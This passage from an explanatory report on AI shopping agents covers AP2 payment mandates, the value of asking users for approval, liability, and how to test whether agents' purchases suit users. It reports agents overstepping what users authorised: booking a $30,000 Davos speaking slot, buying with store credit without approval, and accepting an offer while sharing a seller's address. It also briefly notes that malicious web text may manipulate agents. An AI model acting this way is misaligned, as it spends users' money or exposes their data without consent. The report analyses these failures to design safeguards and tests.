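3. The agent later finds something that seems to fit, and the merchant signs the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order and the payment stay within the user's limits.

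A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can return an error called "unresolved_constraint", which brings the user back to approve the final order. This is close to the rule that an unconfirmed requirement never counts as met, except that the merchant decides when to apply it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of this validation, and the trusted screen, to run in ordinary code with no language model involved. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop malicious text on a web page from manipulating an agent.

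A valid mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase within certain limits. In the current version, these can cover the merchants the agent may use, the items it may buy, the amount it may spend per purchase and in total, how often it may buy, and the dates on which it may pay. These limits are useful, but they don't establish that a purchase suits the user. Maya could sign a mandate that accepts either Flight A or Flight B for up to $550. If the agent then bought Flight A, the order would pass every check and she would miss the dinner. The date limit wouldn't help, because it applies to the day of payment, not the day of travel.

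According to the AP2 documentation, a manipulated agent may still make a poor choice, and the protocol guarantees only that the user's limits will contain the damage. The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for orders between agents and shops, similarly describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds.

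Developers could make mandates better reflect what suits the user by adding new kinds of limit, which AP2 allows if they specify a name, a data format and an evaluation procedure for each. For example, a limit could require a flight to land in Lisbon by 18:30 on Friday, and a merchant's software could then block the sale of Flight A. But no program could evaluate "a comfortable journey for my grandmother" without further information, so that request could not be used as a limit.

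Mandates may take some time to settle even authorisation. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, writes in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026) that the industry still has no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

### What approval adds

Approval gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake. Its value is

share of misfits the user catches × probability of a misfit × loss − effort

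Suppose one purchase in ten doesn't suit the user, the user catches half of these misfits when asked for approval, and reading each approval request takes $2 worth of effort. If a misfit costs $400, asking for approval has a net value of 0.5 × 0.1 × $400 − $2 = $18. If a misfit costs $20, the net value is −$1. Asking is worthwhile only when a misfit costs more than $40.

The benefit of asking for approval depends on how carefully people read the request. If a user catches only 5% of misfits, asking them to approve a purchase with $400 at stake has no net benefit, because the $2 saved on average only offsets their effort. The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and people who approve twenty requests a day probably catch fewer mistakes than people who approve one.

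Many people want to approve purchases before an AI makes them. Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults in early 2026, in which six in ten said they would not let an AI spend any amount without approval. Only 38% were comfortable with an AI completing a purchase. These answers describe attitudes, and someone who insists on approving every purchase can still tap "yes" without reading.

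Users catch an agent's mistakes best when they already know the facts it got wrong. Mint describes how Shalini Dinesh let Meta's agent Muse organise her son's 13th birthday party. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. Dinesh noticed because she knew both children and looked through the list.

The request for approval has to show the facts that would reveal a mistake. "Pay $420 to the airline?" gives Maya no reason to refuse Flight A. She would probably catch the problem if the agent wrote, "This flight lands Saturday at 11:00, after Friday's dinner, and can't be refunded." Since the agent may have misread the landing time, it should copy the time from the airline's data, not its own summary.

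A better check makes approval less useful for catching mistakes. If the check cuts unsuitable choices from one in ten to one in a hundred, the user's approval of a purchase with $400 at stake is worth nothing under the same assumptions. But the formula leaves out consent. People are entitled to decide how to spend their money, even if the agent would have chosen correctly. For small purchases, the user can give permission by setting a spending limit once instead of approving each one, as long as the agent keeps a running total.

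### Three reported cases

The design can be tested against purchases and sales that went wrong. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which cites the New York Times, the agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

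Heyneman's goal was to speak at Davos, and the slot met that goal. A fixed row for total cost would have revealed the problem, because an instruction to find a speaking slot doesn't include how much the person will pay. The agent would have marked the row "unknown" and asked him about the $30,000 before agreeing. The threshold would also have discouraged guessing. Even if the slot had been worth $40,000 to him, a gain of $10,000 after the cost, the agent would have needed to be 75% sure that he could and would pay.

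The agent that bought Annica Benning a bikini with store credit had an approval link, but the link apparently covered only credit cards. The approval step should have applied to the order, not the payment method. A check in the prompt might have prevented this, but code that blocks every order until the user approves it is more dependable. AP2 authorizes the order separately from the payment. A merchant that follows it must receive a checkout mandate before completing any order, including one paid for with store credit.

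Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, was selling a keyboard through Muse. Mint reports that the agent accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised he had set a permission to "Always", though he had expected Muse to keep asking him about offers. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

An "Always" permission allows the agent to act, but it doesn't establish that $600 is enough for this keyboard or that Robb wants this buyer to have his address. A developer can let "Always" turn off the approval request and still require the agent to check that the option suits the user. Muse would then have needed a minimum price from Robb before accepting any offer, and it would have treated sharing his address as irreversible. If Robb had set a minimum of $550 and agreed to share his address with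 any buyer, the same sale would have been fine.

These examples are reconstructions, and each depends on the agent filling in the check honestly. If Heyneman's agent had assumed that a startup founder could afford $30,000 and marked the cost as met, the code would have allowed the payment. Requiring a source for every mark makes this mistake harder, because the agent would have had to point to something Heyneman said.

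### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When the check fails, the user may have to bear the loss. Target updated its terms in March ahead of a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. Under the new terms, quoted in Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, purchases by an agent that the customer has authorised count as "transactions authorized by you". Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the customer intends, and makes customers responsible for reviewing the agent's activity. Its normal returns policy still applies.

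American Express says it will protect "eligible customers" from charges caused by an agent's error when they use certain agents, CBS News reports. A cardholder would need to know whether their agent is covered and what counts as an error. A booking for the wrong evening might not count as an error if it went through as the agent intended.

Being able to return a purchase reduces what the user loses if the agent chooses wrongly. A returnable lamp from Target may cost them only $20 in time and postage if it's wrong, so the agent can buy it on fairly weak evidence. The user can't get their money back on a non-refundable flight, so the agent needs stronger evidence before booking one.

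An agent should count the full loss from a bad purchase, even if insurance would cover part of it. If it counted only the user's share, card insurance that reduced a $400 loss to $20 would lower its threshold for buying from 80% to 17%. The agent would then make many more bad purchases at the card company's expense, and the company would presumably narrow the cover or charge more. The agent should keep the insurance for mistakes that its check misses.

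Mandates, the signed records in AP2, could matter in a dispute because they are meant to show what the user and each company saw. They would support Maya's claim if her limit was $550 and the agent spent $600, but they would support the airline if she had accepted either flight and the agent bought Flight A. To show why the agent chose the wrong flight, she would need its record of the check, which would show whether it asked her about Friday.

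## Testing whether an agent's choices suit its users

An agent's developer should find out before Maya does if the agent books flights without asking about Friday. The developer can run it on trial requests before release, but the test has to record more than whether the agent made a booking. An agent that buys Flight A would pass a test that recorded only bookings, because Maya asked for a flight to Lisbon and got one.

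### What a test has to measure

Suppose the developer turns Maya's request into a test case. She has the Friday dinner, can leave early enough for Flight B, and mentions these facts only if the agent asks. Four agents might behave like this:

| What the agent does | Completes a booking | Meets her requirements | Acts on an unsupported assumption | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books Flight A at once | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
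| Books Flight B at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Asks about Friday, then books Flight B | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Asks about Friday and six details she can change later, then books Flight B | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |

The agent that booked Flight B without asking was right only by luck. The developer can show this by testing a second case, in which Maya makes the same request but has no dinner planned and would rather save $100. An agent that never asks will probably book the same flight in both cases and get one of them wrong.

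The developer should also run the shuffle test on each case and count how often the agent's choice changes.

Returns, cancellations and complaints can reveal problems that test cases missed, but they are hard to interpret. People send back suitable shoes because they changed their minds, and keep a poor $8 phone case because posting it back isn't worth the trouble. Maya can't get a refund on Flight A, so she might never cancel it even if it doesn't suit her, and the booking would count as a success. A developer should therefore compare return rates only between purchases with similar terms, and ask people why they returned things.

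When an agent fails, the developer needs to know which requirement it missed and where it could have found it, because an agent that never opened the user's profile needs a different fix from one that read the profile and ignored it. The 662 shopping tasks in *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) provide this information by spreading each shopper's requirements over the request, a profile that the agent has to look up, and scripted answers to the agent's questions. The best of seven models got 57.1% of tasks right, and the models met requirements less often when they had to uncover them than when they were in plain view.

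Sometimes the seller has published too little for anyone to judge the option. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) uses a benchmark that keeps the agent's task fixed and varies the merchant's website. The paper describes an agent that reads everything a page shows about a stay and still can't tell whether it fits the budget. The agent should then report that it can't tell, and a test that accepts only a purchase as correct would wrongly mark the agent down.

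### Why finding no errors can prove little

Testers can also lack the facts they need. Hallak and colleagues audited car advice from seven models on two easily stated requirements, which wheels the engine drives and whether the gearbox is automatic or manual. They collected three answers from each model to each of 149 Reddit requests that specified at least one of these requirements. They checked the recommended cars against American and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications.

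| Model | Supported | Confirmed conflicts | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama-70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Qwen-80B | 57 | 3 | 387 |
| Nemotron-49B | 59 | 3 | 385 |
| Llama-8B | 36 | 5 | 406 |
| Ministral-14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| All seven | 356 | 34 | 2,739 |

The last column includes some answers in which the agent openly described a trade-off or corrected itself. For most of the 3,129 answers, though, the evidence was inconclusive. For example, a car's name may cover versions with different drivetrains, and half the requests didn't include the country where the person would buy the car.

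It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5.4 never recommends a car that conflicts with these requirements. But if a model's true failure rate is p and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For GPT-5.4's 80 answers, this gives 3.7%, or about one failure in 27. For Claude's 44 answers, it gives 6.6%.

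The answers weren't independent either, because each model answered every request three times. GPT-5.4's 80 supported answers could come from as few as 27 requests. If it made the same recommendation each time it answered a given request, the audit would contain only 27 independent answers, and the limit would rise to 10.5%.

The 367 unresolved answers leave far more room for error. GPT-5.4's failure rate would be 0% if they were all fine and 82% if they were all wrong. The unresolved answers may also differ from those the researchers could judge. A model might name a car vaguely because it can't identify which version has all-wheel drive, and that answer would be the hardest for a tester to check.

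The missing evidence makes it just as hard to judge the models with confirmed conflicts. Ministral's 17 conflicts are 3.8% of its 447 answers but 49% of the 35 that Hallak and colleagues could confirm either way. Neither figure is its failure rate, and they don't use the audit to rank the models, since the set of answers they could judge differed from model to model. An AI assistant did the reviewing, with no independent human check. A car marked "supported" might still be over budget.

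In a similar audit, Hallak and colleagues checked 924 answers to people who wanted wired, wireless or Bluetooth headphones. They found support for 795 answers and conflicts with none, and could not judge the other 129. The share they could judge was 86%, compared with 12% for the cars, because manufacturers usually state how headphones connect. A developer who tests only attributes like this may miss ones the buyer cares about more, such as comfort.

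### Agreement with other people's choices

A tester who can't check the products can compare the agent's picks with what people recommended or bought. Hallak and colleagues also did this, and found that 14.7% to 27.4% of recommendations, depending on the model and product type, matched something named in the Reddit replies to the same request.

These low figures don't measure suitability. The typical request had only three to five replies, each usually with a score of one or two. The researchers' list of names also includes products that people mentioned as comparisons or criticised, so a model could get credit for recommending headphones that a commenter had warned against, or lose credit for recommending a better pair that nobody mentioned.

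The score also depends on what counts as a match. The same car recommendations from GPT-5.4 matched the highest-weighted name 6.8% of the time and any name 24.8% of the time.

A multiple-choice test can avoid some of these problems but create others. Hallak and colleagues had four models choose from five products, one named by the online community and four popular alternatives. The models picked the community's product 46.0% to 62.5% of the time for requests from Reddit, and over 90% of the time for requests from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. But a rule that ignored the request and picked the least popular product beat every model. A developer should try a few such rules on any new test, because if one of them does well, a good score doesn't show that the agent understood the user.

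Purchases are stronger evidence than comments because the buyer spent money. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) grouped three to seven products that one person had bought or rated highly within a week. A language model checked that the products belonged together and wrote a shopping request for them. The agent then had to find those products in a large catalogue. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, found 28.5% of the products for video games but only 2.9% for H&M clothing. The clothing catalogue has almost 105,000 items, and someone who bought one black jumper might have been equally happy with dozens of others.

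When Aouali and colleagues also gave the agent search tools trained on shoppers' behaviour, it recovered many more of the products people had chosen, but an AI judge's relevance ratings for its recommendations did not clearly improve. The two measures evidently capture different things, and neither shows that a product met the buyer's needs. A GPT-5.6 model filtered the product groups, wrote the requests and judged the recommendations, which may have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol.

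### Satisfied users can have poor results

Asking users what they think of an agent's purchases seems a more direct test. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company could compare people's opinions with the prices their agents got.

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each interview lasted less than ten minutes, and Anthropic gave each person's agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking their users to approve anything. The employees met to exchange the goods. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

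Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarks on how accurately Claude had modelled his preferences, and Claude did choose something he liked. But the interview hadn't established what he already owned, so Claude bought something he didn't need.

The company also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same people made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one version and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

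The participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

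The fairness averages may hide some dissatisfaction. If the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a person whose agent sold for too little and then paid too much could give ratings that cancel out. Too few people ranked the models to show that they were indifferent, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. So the experiment supports only the conclusion that a measurable loss of money had little or no apparent effect on what people said about their deals.

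The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues using the company's money. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Nobody received the goods that Haiku bought, so participants rated a list of purchases they would never use. People may judge a purchase, such as a bike, more accurately after using it.

A developer should still collect users' opinions, but with more specific questions. Asking "Did you already own something that does this job?" would have revealed that the snowboard was a duplicate. To detect a poor price, the developer has to compare the deal with what another agent or a careful person could have got, as Anthropic did.

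### Whether an agent succeeds every time

A user makes a given purchase once, so an agent that usually chooses well can still fail that user. In November 2026, Visa announced a benchmark that ran 22 models from 12 developers through 15 shopping scenarios three times each, for a total of 990 runs. In one scenario, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to find out the customer's budget and other requirements through conversation, such as which video formats the television must support, and then decide whether to buy.

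To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and make the right decision, which meant buying nothing if no product fitted. Models passed 57.2% of runs, with the best at 82.2% and the worst at 28.9%. The 42.8% that failed include runs in which the model missed a requirement, so not every failure was a choice of an unsuitable product. About 54% of the failed runs, or 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase.

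Models passed 57.2% of individual attempts, but they passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That second figure would be 19% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 57.2% if each model always passed or always failed a given scenario. The actual figure is in between, so some scenarios are consistently hard for a model and others depend partly on luck. A developer who runs each scenario only once can't tell the two kinds apart.

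Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. The gap is partly a result of the scoring, since a model can't pass without uncovering every requirement. The ranking is also uncertain because each model had only 45 runs. The best model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

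Visa earns money from card payments and offers its own products for purchases made by agents, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting these agents. In its survey of September 2026, only 23% of American consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them. Visa's benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout, payment or placing the order, so it wouldn't detect the error if an agent chose well and then paid for the wrong date.

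### What simulated users can and cannot test

A developer can't ask real people to repeat the same conversation hundreds of times, so many tests use a second language model to play the user. In UserBench (2025), for example, a simulated traveller starts with a vague request and reveals its preferences during the conversation.

Tsaknakis and colleagues test an assistant model with a simulated user and a judge, both played by GPT-4o. The user has one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and answers questions briefly and truthfully. The assistant asks up to ten questions and writes a full answer after each one. The judge checks each answer against the hidden preferences and ends the conversation as soon as an answer meets them all.

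This design makes it easy to measure how quickly an assistant uncovers a preference, but the judge decides when the assistant has asked enough. A booking agent has to decide that for itself, and it can't try ten flights to find one that suits the user.

Repeated judging can also inflate the score. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of unsuitable answers and its errors are independent. If an agent gives an unsuitable answer in each of ten rounds, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tsaknakis and colleagues tested their judge separately, and developers who copy the design should do the same.

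A simulated user's answers can also draw only on what somebody wrote in its script. A script based on that employee's interview might have said that he wanted a snowboard, and the purchase would have passed. Only the employee himself could point out that he already had one.

A developer can measure how closely simulated users match real ones. For example, 50 people could use the agent for their own tasks and then report what they turned out to need. The developer gives each report to a simulated user and runs the same task again. If the agent misses a requirement for 20 of the real people but only 5 of the simulated ones, the simulated users are too helpful. The developer can then make some of them say "I'm not sure", give a wrong answer or stop replying after the third question. Even an imperfect simulation can help the developer choose between two versions of an agent if simulated and real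 users rank the versions in the same order.

### A test plan for a developer

The developer needs two sets of cases. One is a random sample of requests that people have really made, with their permission, to estimate how often the agent makes an unsuitable purchase. The other consists of difficult cases that expose particular faults:

| Case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Only the user knows a requirement | Ask before buying |
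| The user's history contains the answer | Use it without asking |
| The history is out of date | Follow the newer information, or ask |
| No option meets the requirements | Decline and explain why |
| The seller doesn't state an essential fact | Find it elsewhere, ask or decline |
| Several options are suitable | Choose any of them |
| The first or sponsored option fails a requirement | Reject it |
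| The user already owns the product | Mention this before buying |

The difficult cases shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because they are more common in the test than in real life.

For each case, two people separately mark every option as suitable, unsuitable or impossible to judge before they see what the agent chose. Where possible, the person who made the request should check these marks. The developer then runs the agent three times on each case, changing the order of the options, and counts the case as a failure if any run ends in an unsuitable purchase. The repeats make the test stricter, but the sample size is still 300 cases, not 900.

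The main measure is the share of cases that fail in this way. The developer should also record:

- how many of the necessary questions the agent asked, and how many of its questions were needless;
- how often it acted on an assumption that nothing in the record supported;
- how often its choice changed with the order of the options;
- how often it declined although a suitable option was available.

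Without the last measure, an agent that never bought anything would get a perfect score.

The number of test cases depends on the failure rate the developer needs to rule out. Suppose an agent saves a user $10 worth of time on each flight booking, and an unsuitable flight costs them $600. The user is worse off on average if more than about 1.7% of bookings are unsuitable, so a target of 1% leaves a small margin. If an agent saves $2 worth of time on each lunch order and a mistake costs $20, the user breaks even at 10%, and a target of 5% would be enough.

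The formula from the car audit also gives the number of independent cases needed to rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fail | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

If marking the options in each case takes ten minutes, 473 cases would keep two people busy for about two weeks. That seems reasonable for an agent that buys non-refundable flights. The developer has to set the number of cases in advance, since anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes release a bad agent.

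Detecting a modest improvement takes more cases. To show that a new version asks 85% of necessary questions instead of 80%, the developer would need about 900 such questions for each version, or fewer if both versions work on the same cases.

Before a full release, a small group of real users should try the agent on purchases they can cancel. A few weeks later, the developer should ask them what they returned, what they had to fix and what they wish the agent had asked.

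Any of the following should block the release of an agent that makes non-refundable bookings:

1. More than one of the 473 cases ends in an unsuitable purchase. A purchase that the markers can't judge counts as unsuitable, because the agent had no more evidence than they did.
2. The agent makes a payment or reveals personal information without a required check or approval, even once.
3. Its choice changes when the developer changes only which seller pays a commission.
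4. In the trial with real users, it repeatedly misses a kind of requirement that the test cases don't cover.

The developer should improve an agent that asks needless questions or switches between two suitable flights, but these faults needn't delay its release. If the agent does fail, the developer should fix it and test it on new cases, because passing the old ones may only show that it has learned the answers.
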